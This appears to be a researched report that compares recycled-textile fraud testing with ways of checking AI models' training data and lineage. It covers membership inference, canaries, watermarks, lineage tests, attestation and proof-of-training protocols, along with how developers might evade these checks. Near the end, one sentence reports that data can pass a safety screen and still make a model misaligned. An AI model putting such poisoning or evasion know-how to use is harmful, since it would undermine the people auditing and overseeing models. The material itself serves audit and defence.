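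Huawei released the weights of a language model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days an anonymous group, HonestAGI, posted an analysis on GitHub arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch. The group measured how widely the weights spread in one part of each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Bin Adil and Aamir give correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and above 0.9 for models known to be related. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of false claims about its investment in training, according to Pakistan Today's *Huawei denies claims that its Pangu Pro Moe model copied Alibaba’s Qwen*.

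Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the accusation on 5 July. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and that it had designed Pangu for Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Borrowed code would not explain similar weights, because two companies can run the same training code and end up with unrelated weights.

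HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that newspapers covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The correlation is a reason for suspicion, but the dispute remains unresolved because the accuser is anonymous and the denial came without published training records.

### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

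South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had to rule on disputed claims in its contest to build national AI models that would not depend on foreign companies. One criterion was that the five teams had developed their models from scratch. After the teams presented their work in public on 30 December 2025, accusations spread that three of them, Upstage, Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, had not done so (Digital Today).

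Critics said that Upstage, a start-up in Seoul, had copied its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded on 2 January by holding a public session where he showed training logs, experimental data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry still said it would verify the model further.

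Naver Cloud had used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen without changing its weights. The encoder converts input into numbers for the main model to work on. According to the Asia Business Daily, the government allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The government disregarded this explanation because Naver had sent it after the evaluation began.

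On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement and NC AI for its scores. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced, although an official said the evaluators had raised issues about Upstage too. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it announced an extra round to select another. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they were not considering entering, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026).

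Naver and the ministry agreed on the main fact but not on whether it mattered. A borrowed component can be a small share of a model's weights and still leave a country dependent on a foreign supplier for how the model handles its input. A "from scratch" requirement needs a clear boundary, just as mass-balance accounting does, and teams that learn the boundary during the evaluation are likely to feel cheated. The ministry's case would have been stronger if it had required every team to list borrowed components at the start.

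### A coding model with an unnamed base

Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

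Moonshot did not object to Cursor's use of its model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor therefore had a right to use the model, but it had not told its customers, and those with a policy about Chinese software might have wanted to know.

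Readers can learn little about the training data from Robinson's figure of one quarter. Moonshot chose the text for the original pretraining, so anyone who wanted to know whether Composer 2 had been trained on a particular novel would have to ask both companies.

The licence may also have required Cursor to credit the base model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and not a strong source, says that products with more than 20 million dollars of monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2.5", and that Cursor was well above that level. It also says that Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on the same base in May and named the base at the start of the announcement.

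### Who had to check

The cases fall into three kinds: careless records, undeclared inputs and open denials. Records are careless when someone loses or mislabels information with no sign of intent. An undeclared input is missing from the developer's public account, just as one in recycling is missing from the records. In an open denial, the developer rejects the accusation, and outsiders may not be able to tell who is right.

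| Case | Kind | Who had a duty to check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Licence labels on public datasets and models | Mostly careless records | Nobody on the hosting site; uploaders describe their own work |
| Firefly | Undeclared input | No outside body |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Open denial | No outside body |
| Solar Open 100B (Upstage) | Open denial, supported by the company's records | The ministry |
| Naver Cloud's model | Closest to undeclared input, though Naver admitted the use | The ministry |
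| Composer 2 | Undeclared input, admitted after users found it | No outside body |

Firefly is the hardest to classify because Adobe staff had discussed the images openly on Discord, though that was little help to a company reading Adobe's sales material. In a post quoted by Creative Bloq, the Bloomberg reporter Metz denied that the images were contamination and called their inclusion a deliberate choice, which the employee's message supports.

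Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, said Adobe didn't have to reveal Firefly's training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers (Berkman Klein Center, *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*, 2024). Under that standard, a company that says nothing is safer than one that makes a claim and leaves something out. The South Korean case was the only one in which someone with authority had to reach a decision. The ministry reached it within about two weeks of the public accusations because it had made independence a condition of staying in the contest.

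### Companies that nobody outside can inspect

All of the surveys counted errors in public material, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies that keep their data private make false claims. Openness can even make a developer look worse, because disclosing more gives others more places to find mistakes. Hong and colleagues mapped 681 datasets, models and other components for OLMo 3, and found indirect use of Llama among them. They mapped only 38 components for GPT-4 because OpenAI disclosed so little.

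The part that researchers can inspect is also shrinking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. The study did not cover models that customers can reach only over the internet.

The individual cases are not a representative sample either, because only those that leave a trace come to light, as with the recycling frauds. Adobe's staff wrote about the images, Huawei published its weights, and Cursor's users found references to Kimi.

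South Korea's contest is the only case in which the total number of developers is known. Three of the five teams faced accusations, and one lost its place over its model's independence. But rivals in a contest have a strong reason to examine each other's models, and five teams are too few to estimate a rate for other developers. Companies that keep their models closed may make false claims less often, because they employ lawyers and have more to lose in court, or more often, because they are less likely to be caught.

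Random audits of closed models would give a fair estimate of how common careless records are. But like the file-tracing checks suggested earlier, they would miss data that a developer had not declared.

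## Laboratory tests on materials, datasets and models

A test of the finished product might catch undeclared inputs, because it doesn't depend on the seller's records. Textile laboratories have been working on such a test for recycled polyester, and computer scientists on tests for language models.

### The acid in old bottles

Manufacturers of polyester for bottles usually replace a little of the terephthalic acid, one of polyester's main ingredients, with isophthalic acid. According to *Detecting recycled textile materials in final products*, by the Belgian textile research centre Centexbel, yarn makers never use this modified polyester as a virgin raw material. So if Centexbel finds isophthalic acid in a shirt, the fibre almost certainly contains bottle material. Nearly all recycled polyester comes from bottles (99 per cent, according to the testing company SGS), so the marker covers most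 recycled polyester.

Laboratories also use isophthalic acid to estimate the recycled share of a shirt. They assume that bottles contain about 2.3 per cent of the acid, so a shirt with half that proportion should be half recycled. But some bottle makers use other proportions. If a mill's bottles contained only 1.5 per cent, a shirt made entirely from them would appear to be 65 per cent recycled, and an honest mill would fail the test. Polyester recycled from other waste may contain no isophthalic acid, so a shirt without it could still be recycled.

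A dishonest mill can also pass the test. Pratik Ichhaporia of the testing company Eurofins told a webinar covered by Apparel Views that suppliers can fake a result by adding isophthalic acid to virgin polymer pellets. Centexbel's explanation implies that a mill could also buy and spin virgin bottle-grade polymer, which already contains the acid.

Eurofins sells a newer test that examines the polymer itself. Each time polyester is melted, some of its chains break, which slightly changes how it later melts and solidifies. The laboratory heats a sample and records how much heat it absorbs, looking for signs of earlier melting. Eurofins says the test works on pellets, fibres and finished garments, including polyester recycled from clothing. Its claim that nobody can falsify the result seems too strong. Makers of virgin yarn also melt their polymer to spin it, so the test has to detect extra melting,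 and a mill could presumably melt virgin pellets once more than necessary. An independent laboratory could check whether those pellets would pass as recycled and whether the extra melting would cost less than buying recycled polymer.

*Detecting Recycled Content in a Textile Product* (2025), published by the Confederation of the German Textile and Fashion Industry, reports how several German research institutes compared methods on identical samples. The institutes could recognise polyester made from recycled granulate but could not determine the percentage. They had no reference data for polyester recycled by shredding fabric back into fibres. Recycled cotton was even harder to identify, because shredded cotton differs from new cotton mainly in having shorter fibres. Centexbel also looks for frayed ends and stray blue fibres from old jeans, but finds fewer of these clues as recycling improves.

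The German team also ran into a circular problem, because a laboratory chooses its method according to what the garment is made of but often has only the label to go by, which may be wrong. The confederation concluded that tests cost too much and that there are no agreed reference values. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to pay for compulsory testing, but Centexbel, which sells tests, also says that no general method exists.

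Chemical recycling adds a further difficulty because some recyclers rebuild polyester from its ingredients. Chemical recyclers supply about 2 per cent of recycled polyester, and the German team could not say how to classify their product. texfash's *Fibre Traceability Systems Cannot Meet New Regulatory Evidence Standards, New Paper Argues* describes a paper which holds that nobody can distinguish recycled from virgin polyester once the polymer chains have formed. That is plausible for rebuilt polyester but too broad for polyester made from melted bottles, which the German laboratories did recognise.

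### The 62 per cent result

*Net closes on rPET fraud as testing market expands* (Mathews, 2022) reports that in an 18-month laboratory investigation of "dozens of products", 62 per cent contained less recycled polyester than their sellers claimed, or none. The trade magazine's public summary doesn't name the laboratory.

The figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole. If the laboratory tested 50 products, the margin of sampling error would be about 13 percentage points either way. How it chose them is a larger uncertainty, because a laboratory that tests garments it already suspects will find more fraud than one that picks them at random. The 62 per cent also combines shirts with slightly too little recycled fibre and shirts with none, and an error in measuring percentages would affect the two groups very differently. The investigators were developing a new test at the time, and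 a high failure rate would help to sell it. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how many genuinely recycled garments the test failed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. In *Fashion’s green strategy is making microplastic pollution worse* (2025), the campaign group Changing Markets raised a similar suspicion about the fast-fashion company Shein. Shein's recycled polyester shed microplastics at about the same rate as its virgin polyester, and the group suggests that some of the clothes may have been wrongly labelled. Shedding is an indirect clue, though, since it also depends on how a factory knits and finishes the fabric, and Euronews (2025) notes that the study covered only a small number of garments from five brands.

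Shops rely on certificates to support recycled polyester claims. For *Can retailers back up recycled polyester claims?*, Consumer NZ asked four New Zealand retailers for evidence, and two produced valid transaction certificates. A third sent documents only after seeing a draft of the article. The fourth referred Consumer NZ to a fibre brand's website without confirming that the jacket it sold contained that fibre.

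### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that a person was a patient. The method is called an "attack" because it began as a threat to privacy, but authors and publishers now want to use it as evidence.

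Training reduces a model's loss, or prediction error, on the training data, so a low loss on an article is a sign that the developer used it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simple version that uses only this fact. But a low loss can also mean that the text is easy. A model can predict most of a standard rental contract without having seen that particular one. Stronger versions therefore compare two models:

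1. The tester chooses a text, such as a newspaper article, and obtains the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens.
2. The tester averages these into a loss for the whole article.
3. The tester calculates the same loss with a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but trained without the article.
4. If the first model's loss is lower by more than some threshold, the tester concludes that the article was in its training data.
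5. To set the threshold, the tester repeats the procedure on articles that the model certainly never saw. If 1 in 100 of them passes the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent.

The developer can prevent all this by withholding the probabilities. If the developer discloses them, the test depends on steps 3 and 5, which require a suitable reference model and suitable unseen articles.

### The error rate that nobody can measure

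Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider cannot prove a commercial model was trained on a text by showing that the model has a low loss on it. A newspaper accusing a developer, for example, would have to show that a model trained without its article would very rarely have such a low loss. To measure how rarely, it would need to train the same model many times without the article, but it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and could not afford the computing anyway. The false-positive rate is therefore unknown, and the developer can always say that the low loss was a coincidence.

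The paper considers three substitutes. A tester could use articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, since the model cannot have seen them. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be harder for the model for that reason alone. Using articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in events, but this works for few texts, and the developer may have copied a given newspaper a year before the cutoff.

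The third substitute is an unpublished draft. To show why it fails, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its training data, its model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries. Publishing the books changed the rest of the web, so the unpublished version is no longer a fair comparison.

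*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether commercial models could distinguish real passages in books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, from AI-written paraphrases. It compared books published before and after each model's training cutoff. Better recognition of the older books suggests that the developer trained on them, but older and newer books may differ in other ways. The smaller model GPT-4o Mini recognised little, but the team said this might be because it had memorised less, rather than because OpenAI had trained it on different data.

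### What the tests can do with a good reference model

Researchers can train the missing reference models when they study smaller models of their own. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They used LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, which compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

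The team measured success by the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With 128 reference models and normal training, the attack's best score was 0.699, and it scored only 0.553 on the largest model. It did better when the team trained models in less usual ways. On one small model, its score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team trained the model for two passes over half as much data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, among the texts LiRA flags, the share that were really training data falls sharply when the model is well trained and training texts are rare among those tested. It recommends using LiRA to rank texts by suspicion.

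*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment so far. The Allen Institute for AI had published everything needed to repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights. The team matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data and held back the other. They reran this last stretch of training and compared the result with the institute's own model, which had seen the same data in the same order except for the added documents.

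The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once and had not seen either document before. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average. In 85 per cent of pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. But a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the random variation within each document raised this to 8.8 per cent. Documents varied too much for a 2 per cent gain to identify most of them individually.

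If a tester applied the 3.8 per cent version to 100,000 documents, of which the developer had used 200, the test would flag about 8 of the 200, along with about 1,000 that the developer never used.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single ones. The same team calculated that, with an ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was another official run that had seen the data in a different order, and 87 when it was a checkpoint from before the final stage, a weaker comparison that anyone can download. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore detect use of its work much more easily than a blogger with one, provided it has a close comparison model and comparable articles that the developer did not use.

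The second condition is as strict as Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests. Training on some papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers that were not in its training data. This indirect gain was larger than the extra gain from training on a paper itself. When the team compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9 per cent of trials. Averaging over more papers would not have helped, because they all shared the same advantage.

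Several other factors change the odds:

- **Repetition.** Banaei and colleagues caught 14 per cent of arXiv papers that the model had seen twice, 41 per cent of those it had seen four times and 79 per cent after eight. These figures are rough, with only about a hundred pairs at each level.
- **Type of text.** Given a separate threshold for each kind of document, they caught 52 per cent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of full arXiv papers.
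- **Later training.** After the full fine-tuning recipe, 89 per cent of the average effect remained, so fine-tuning does not hide earlier data.
- **Amount of other data.** Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that models memorise a text less well if it makes up a smaller part of the training data. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, which should weaken the signal from each document.

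A developer can also weaken the signal deliberately. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) examines developers who rewrite texts before training, which defeats tests that look for the original wording, and proposes using another language model to guess how the texts were rewritten. Accidental changes can weaken the signal too. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of papers and tested with text from the PDFs, the effect was about a third as large.

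### Canaries

To measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer trained on a text, Zhang and colleagues propose creating the comparison texts in advance. A publisher generates 1,000 random strings, such as "vR8xJ4tG", picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page as a "canary". After a model comes out, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on them. If the developer never used the page, the canary is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it has the lowest loss is 1 in 1,000.

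More generally, if the publisher draws one string from *N* and will accept any rank up to *k* as proof, then

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

If the canary ranks in the top ten of 1,000 strings, the probability of that happening by accident is at most 1 per cent. The publisher needs no reference model and no knowledge of the developer's data, because the other 999 strings are the comparison. It has to fix the rank cutoff, *k*, before looking at the results. It should also account for the number of models it tests. With 50 unrelated models, the chance that at least one ranks the canary first by accident is about 5 per cent.

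The calculation holds only if the publisher draws the string at random and the string can affect the model only through the page. A meaningless string helps because people are unlikely to quote it. But the publisher could cheat by also posting the string on open websites, where a developer that had respected the publisher's wishes would still pick it up. The publisher could also claim afterwards that whichever string ranked first was the one it had published. Depositing the list and the chosen string with a third party before publication would be a practical safeguard, though it is not part of the paper's proposal.

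Mapmakers used to draw invented streets so that they could recognise copies. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. With the developers' cooperation, the team added made-up sequences to the training data, which let them detect the use of content that ordinary membership inference missed.

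Getting a model to remember a canary is difficult. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for random-looking codes that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. A publisher can put the same canary on 90 pages, but developers delete repeated text and could accidentally remove all the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying each copy slightly so that the copies survive this filtering, but notes that a developer who knows about them could remove them deliberately.

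Watermarked rewording is harder to remove because the text contains no odd strings. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each document several times. For each version, a secret random key makes the rewriting model slightly more likely to choose some words over others. The author publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If a model consistently predicts the published versions better than the private ones, its developer probably trained on the published ones. Language models tend to predict AI paraphrases better than human text, which would bias a comparison between the two. The test avoids this bias because the same process produces all the versions.

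The team tested STAMP on four sets of exam-style questions, adding each set once to 6.7 billion tokens of training text. Each set was less than 0.001 per cent of the total. STAMP detected all four, with odds of coincidence between about 7 in 10,000 and 7 in a million, and gave no false positives on models that were not trained on the questions. Ordinary membership inference did no better than chance. The test used groups of questions rather than single documents, and a model with only a billion weights. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes a similar method that also detected every dataset used in training without a false positive.

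Canaries and watermarks work only for texts that their owners mark before publication. For texts already published without them, Zhang and colleagues accept a third kind of proof, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A model is extremely unlikely to produce such a passage word for word unless it trained on that text or a copy of it elsewhere. But models don't reproduce most of their training text this way, so a failed attempt proves little.

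### Testing a model's parentage

Model lineage tests check whether a developer built one model from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require access to either model's weights. The test sends both models the same random, unpredictable prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model should match its parent unusually often.

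They also compare the suspected child with control models that are not its parents, to establish how much agreement is unusual. If the child agrees with the suspected parent on 60 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45 per cent, the gap is more than ten times what chance would normally produce. They identify a parent only if its agreement is significantly higher than that of every control, and they require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

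Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real parent-child links. When they already suspected a particular parent, the test almost never wrongly named it as the parent. More prompts uncovered more links but also more false ones, because the test picked up small similarities between unrelated models.

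The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. In the more varied of the two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of the named parents were correct when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. A medical model, for example, will agree with other medical models more than with general ones, so without medical controls, shared subject matter may look like shared ancestry.

Heavy further training can make a child model too different from its parent for the test to link them, though at some point that training costs nearly as much as training from scratch. The team did not test models that developers had deliberately disguised, for instance by adding noise to their answers. Where both models' weights are public, a tester can compare the weights directly, as HonestAGI did in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu.

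A model may have several ancestors, especially if a developer merged them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes a method that returns a list. The method finds a model that is significantly closer to the target than expected, sets it aside, and repeats until no remaining model stands out. The tester chooses a confidence level in advance, and the list should contain all the true relatives with at least that probability.

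Comparing weights would probably not detect distillation, because a student model that learns from a teacher's answers can start from its own random weights. An output test might detect the resemblance but could not easily tell distillation from fine-tuning or from similar training data. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) describes a test in which the teacher's developer watermarks the teacher's answers with a secret key. If another model's answers later show a statistical link to that key, its developer probably trained it on the teacher's output. The teacher's developer has to start watermarking before anyone copies the answers.

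### Screening data before training

Screening a dataset is like inspecting bales as they arrive at the mill. The screener searches the files for particular texts and removes any matches before training. Wei and colleagues screened the training data for their Hubble models to make sure it did not already contain the passages they planned to insert. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the total. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 terabytes of training data for any stretch of at least 40 words that matched their test documents, and replaced 156 documents as a result.

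Searching the training files for matching text can show that a work is absent better than any test on a finished model. If a novel shares no 40-word stretch with the files, they don't contain a plain copy of it, though they could still contain a translation, a paraphrase or a collection of short quotations. The search also covers only the files the developer handed over.

Screening for harmful material is harder because the screener has no complete list of texts to look for. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

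### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result shows | How someone could cheat | What it compares against | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isophthalic acid | The polyester is of the bottle type | Add the acid to virgin polymer | A typical level in bottles, which varies | Little, since some recycled polyester has none |
| Thermal history of polyester | Someone has melted the polymer repeatedly | Perhaps melt virgin polymer again | No agreed reference values | Little for chemically recycled polymer |
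| Membership inference | The developer probably used a collection, or occasionally a single text | Rewrite the text before training | A close reference model, rarely available | Almost nothing about a single text |
| Canary or watermark | The developer used the marked text | Developer: filter out the marks. Publisher: plant a canary elsewhere | Unpublished strings or versions | Little, since the model may not have memorised the marks |
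| Lineage test | One model probably descends from another | Train heavily or disguise the outputs | Unrelated models | Some evidence of independence |
| Dataset screening | The files contain a listed text | Withhold files | The listed texts | No plain copies in the files supplied |

A mill that cheats adds isophthalic acid, the marker, so that the laboratory finds recycled material. This takes some effort and leaves a supplier with purchases to explain. An AI developer that falsely claims to have used only licensed data would instead remove the traces of other data so that the tester finds nothing, but it may not need to, because most single texts go undetected anyway.

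If a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer trained on a certain article, a negative result from the OLMo test, with its 3.8 per cent detection rate, lowers that chance only to about 49 per cent. To check a developer's claim that it "used nothing unlicensed", the buyer would have to repeat the test for every unlicensed text in the world. A negative lineage test is stronger evidence, since there are few plausible parent models and the test catches most ordinary fine-tuning.

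The isophthalic acid test is easy to cheat because the marker is well known and anyone can buy it. A canary is harder to imitate because its owner keeps it secret until the test. The German textile researchers mention added markers as a possible solution, and a recycler could mix a tracer into genuine recycled polymer. The tracer would work like a canary as long as it stayed secret, but a mill could still dilute the marked polymer with virgin material unless the laboratory measured how much tracer remained.

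Data owners could use the same idea to trace leaks. A publisher that licenses its archive to twelve developers could put a different canary in each copy. If an unlicensed developer's model ranks the canary from one customer's copy first out of 1,000 strings, the publisher has strong evidence that the archive leaked and knows which customer to ask.

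## Signed records and proofs of training runs

Tests on a finished model fail to detect most of the individual texts it was trained on, so a developer that wants outsiders to believe its list of training data needs evidence from the training itself. The simplest kind is a signed statement of what data was used. Stronger kinds rely on a tamper-resistant chip that confirms which software ran, or on a procedure that lets an outsider check that the declared data produced the weights.

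### Signing the record

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file, dataset or model. It uses a hash function and a digital signature. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, which changes if even one character of the file changes. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since.

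*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says a developer should sign a statement that includes the datasets with their versions and digests, the training code, the versions of supporting software, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The statement also contains the digest of the finished model file, so it applies to that file alone. Recycling certificates are tied less closely to the goods, because a trader can ship different yarn with a valid transaction certificate.

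A company that wants to use someone else's model could then install what Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate, software that checks the signatures, scans the file for malicious code, and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public website, in a file format that allows hidden code to run when opened. The gate quarantines the model until someone supplies a signature or repackages the file in a safe format.

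Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate, and they don't assume that signed records will be available or reliable. Most models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, so a strict gate there would probably quarantine most of the models it checked.

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. A developer can sign a list of training data that leaves out pirated books. The signature does prevent the developer from secretly changing that list once a dispute begins.

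### Hardware that vouches for the software

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how an outsider can check which program the hardware loaded. When the program starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the outsider finds that the signed digest matches that of a published training program, genuine hardware loaded that program. On recent Nvidia systems, the protection extends to the graphics chips (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them.

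For years this worked only on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *PAL*M* (2026) points out that GPUs with the same protection, such as Nvidia's H100, now allow training inside the protected area. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) offers a compromise for data centres with older GPUs. A small trusted program on the main processor keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results.

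The hardware's signature covers the program but not the data. To support a claim about the data, the training program would also have to hash every file it reads and sign those digests together with the digest of the weights it produces. An outsider who had read the program would then know that the signed record lists every input, including any the developer would rather hide. If the developer later trained the model further, the released weights would no longer match the signed digest.

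*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the overhead is low but that users have to trust the chip maker and its security engineering. The chip maker takes over part of the certification body's role. It has less reason to be lenient with any one customer, since the chip signs automatically. But a single flaw in the chip's design could let many developers forge attestations, and a developer that owns the machines has plenty of time to look for one.

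### Proof of training data

Proof of training data relies on checking the training run instead of trusting a chip. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines it as a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

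The verifier retrains only a few stretches of the run between checkpoints, since a government that repeated the whole run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Retraining never gives exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware, so the verifier accepts a stretch if the new weights are close enough to the declared ones.

For the remaining stretches, Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test. Models briefly memorise what they have just seen, so the verifier calculates

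*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss of checkpoint *W* on unseen texts) − (loss of *W* on text *d*)

If the transcript lists a text between checkpoints 6 and 7, *M* should jump at checkpoint 7 and then fade. If many of the listed texts show no jump, the developer skipped them or invented the checkpoint. The team saw the jump and fade in GPT-2 and in models of up to about a billion weights, and its checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run.

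The developer must also commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could train in secret, claim that the finished model's weights were its random starting weights, and present a transcript in which the weights did not need to change.

The protocol is weak at detecting undeclared additions. The memorisation test checks whether the model saw the declared texts. A developer that trained on all of them and a thousand pirated novels would pass, because the model would still show signs of having memorised the declared texts. Retraining might expose the novels, but only if the verifier happened to choose a part of the run that used them. Choi and colleagues accept that any verifier using much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a difference of a few texts, and they focus on larger deviations. The verifier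 also needs to see all the data and weights, which few companies would allow.

### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, set out to catch additions as well. Their software runs beside the training program on the developer's machines and does the following at every update of the weights:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the current weights and another of the optimizer state, which is a running record of recent updates that helps to determine the next one. It also hashes the batch of data.
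2. After the update, it fingerprints the weights and the optimizer state again.
3. It derives a random number from everything recorded so far. If the number falls below a threshold, it selects the step for replay. In the tests, this happened for 1 per cent of steps.
4. It repeats a selected step from the same starting point, using the declared batch and the declared training procedure, and compares the results.
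5. It adds the hash of the previous record and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

The records form a chain. The weights after step 500 must match the weights before step 501, so the developer can't slip in an unrecorded session of training between them. Altering an old record would break the link to the next one. The developer can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed, because the choice of which steps to replay depends on fingerprints the software has already recorded. A developer might still abandon a run after a failed replay and try again, so the verifier has to register each run when it starts and count an abandoned one as a failure.

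The fingerprint has to be quick enough to compute at every step. The software multiplies each matrix of weights *θ* by a fixed matrix *Q* with a few random, orthogonal columns, then hashes the product *θQ*. If *Q* has *l* columns, changing *l* or fewer weights in a row always changes the product. Changing more might not, so each replay also compares one weight chosen at random.

Besides helping to catch cheats, the batch records let people check whether the recorded data contains a particular text. The software hashes the whole batch and also every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, so anyone who has a text can hash its passages in the same way and look for them in the record, without seeing the rest of the data. A novelist could search for her book this way, but she wouldn't find a translation or paraphrase of it.

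Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the declared training procedure, because a developer could otherwise hide a large collection of text in its code, where an inspection of the training batches would not find it.

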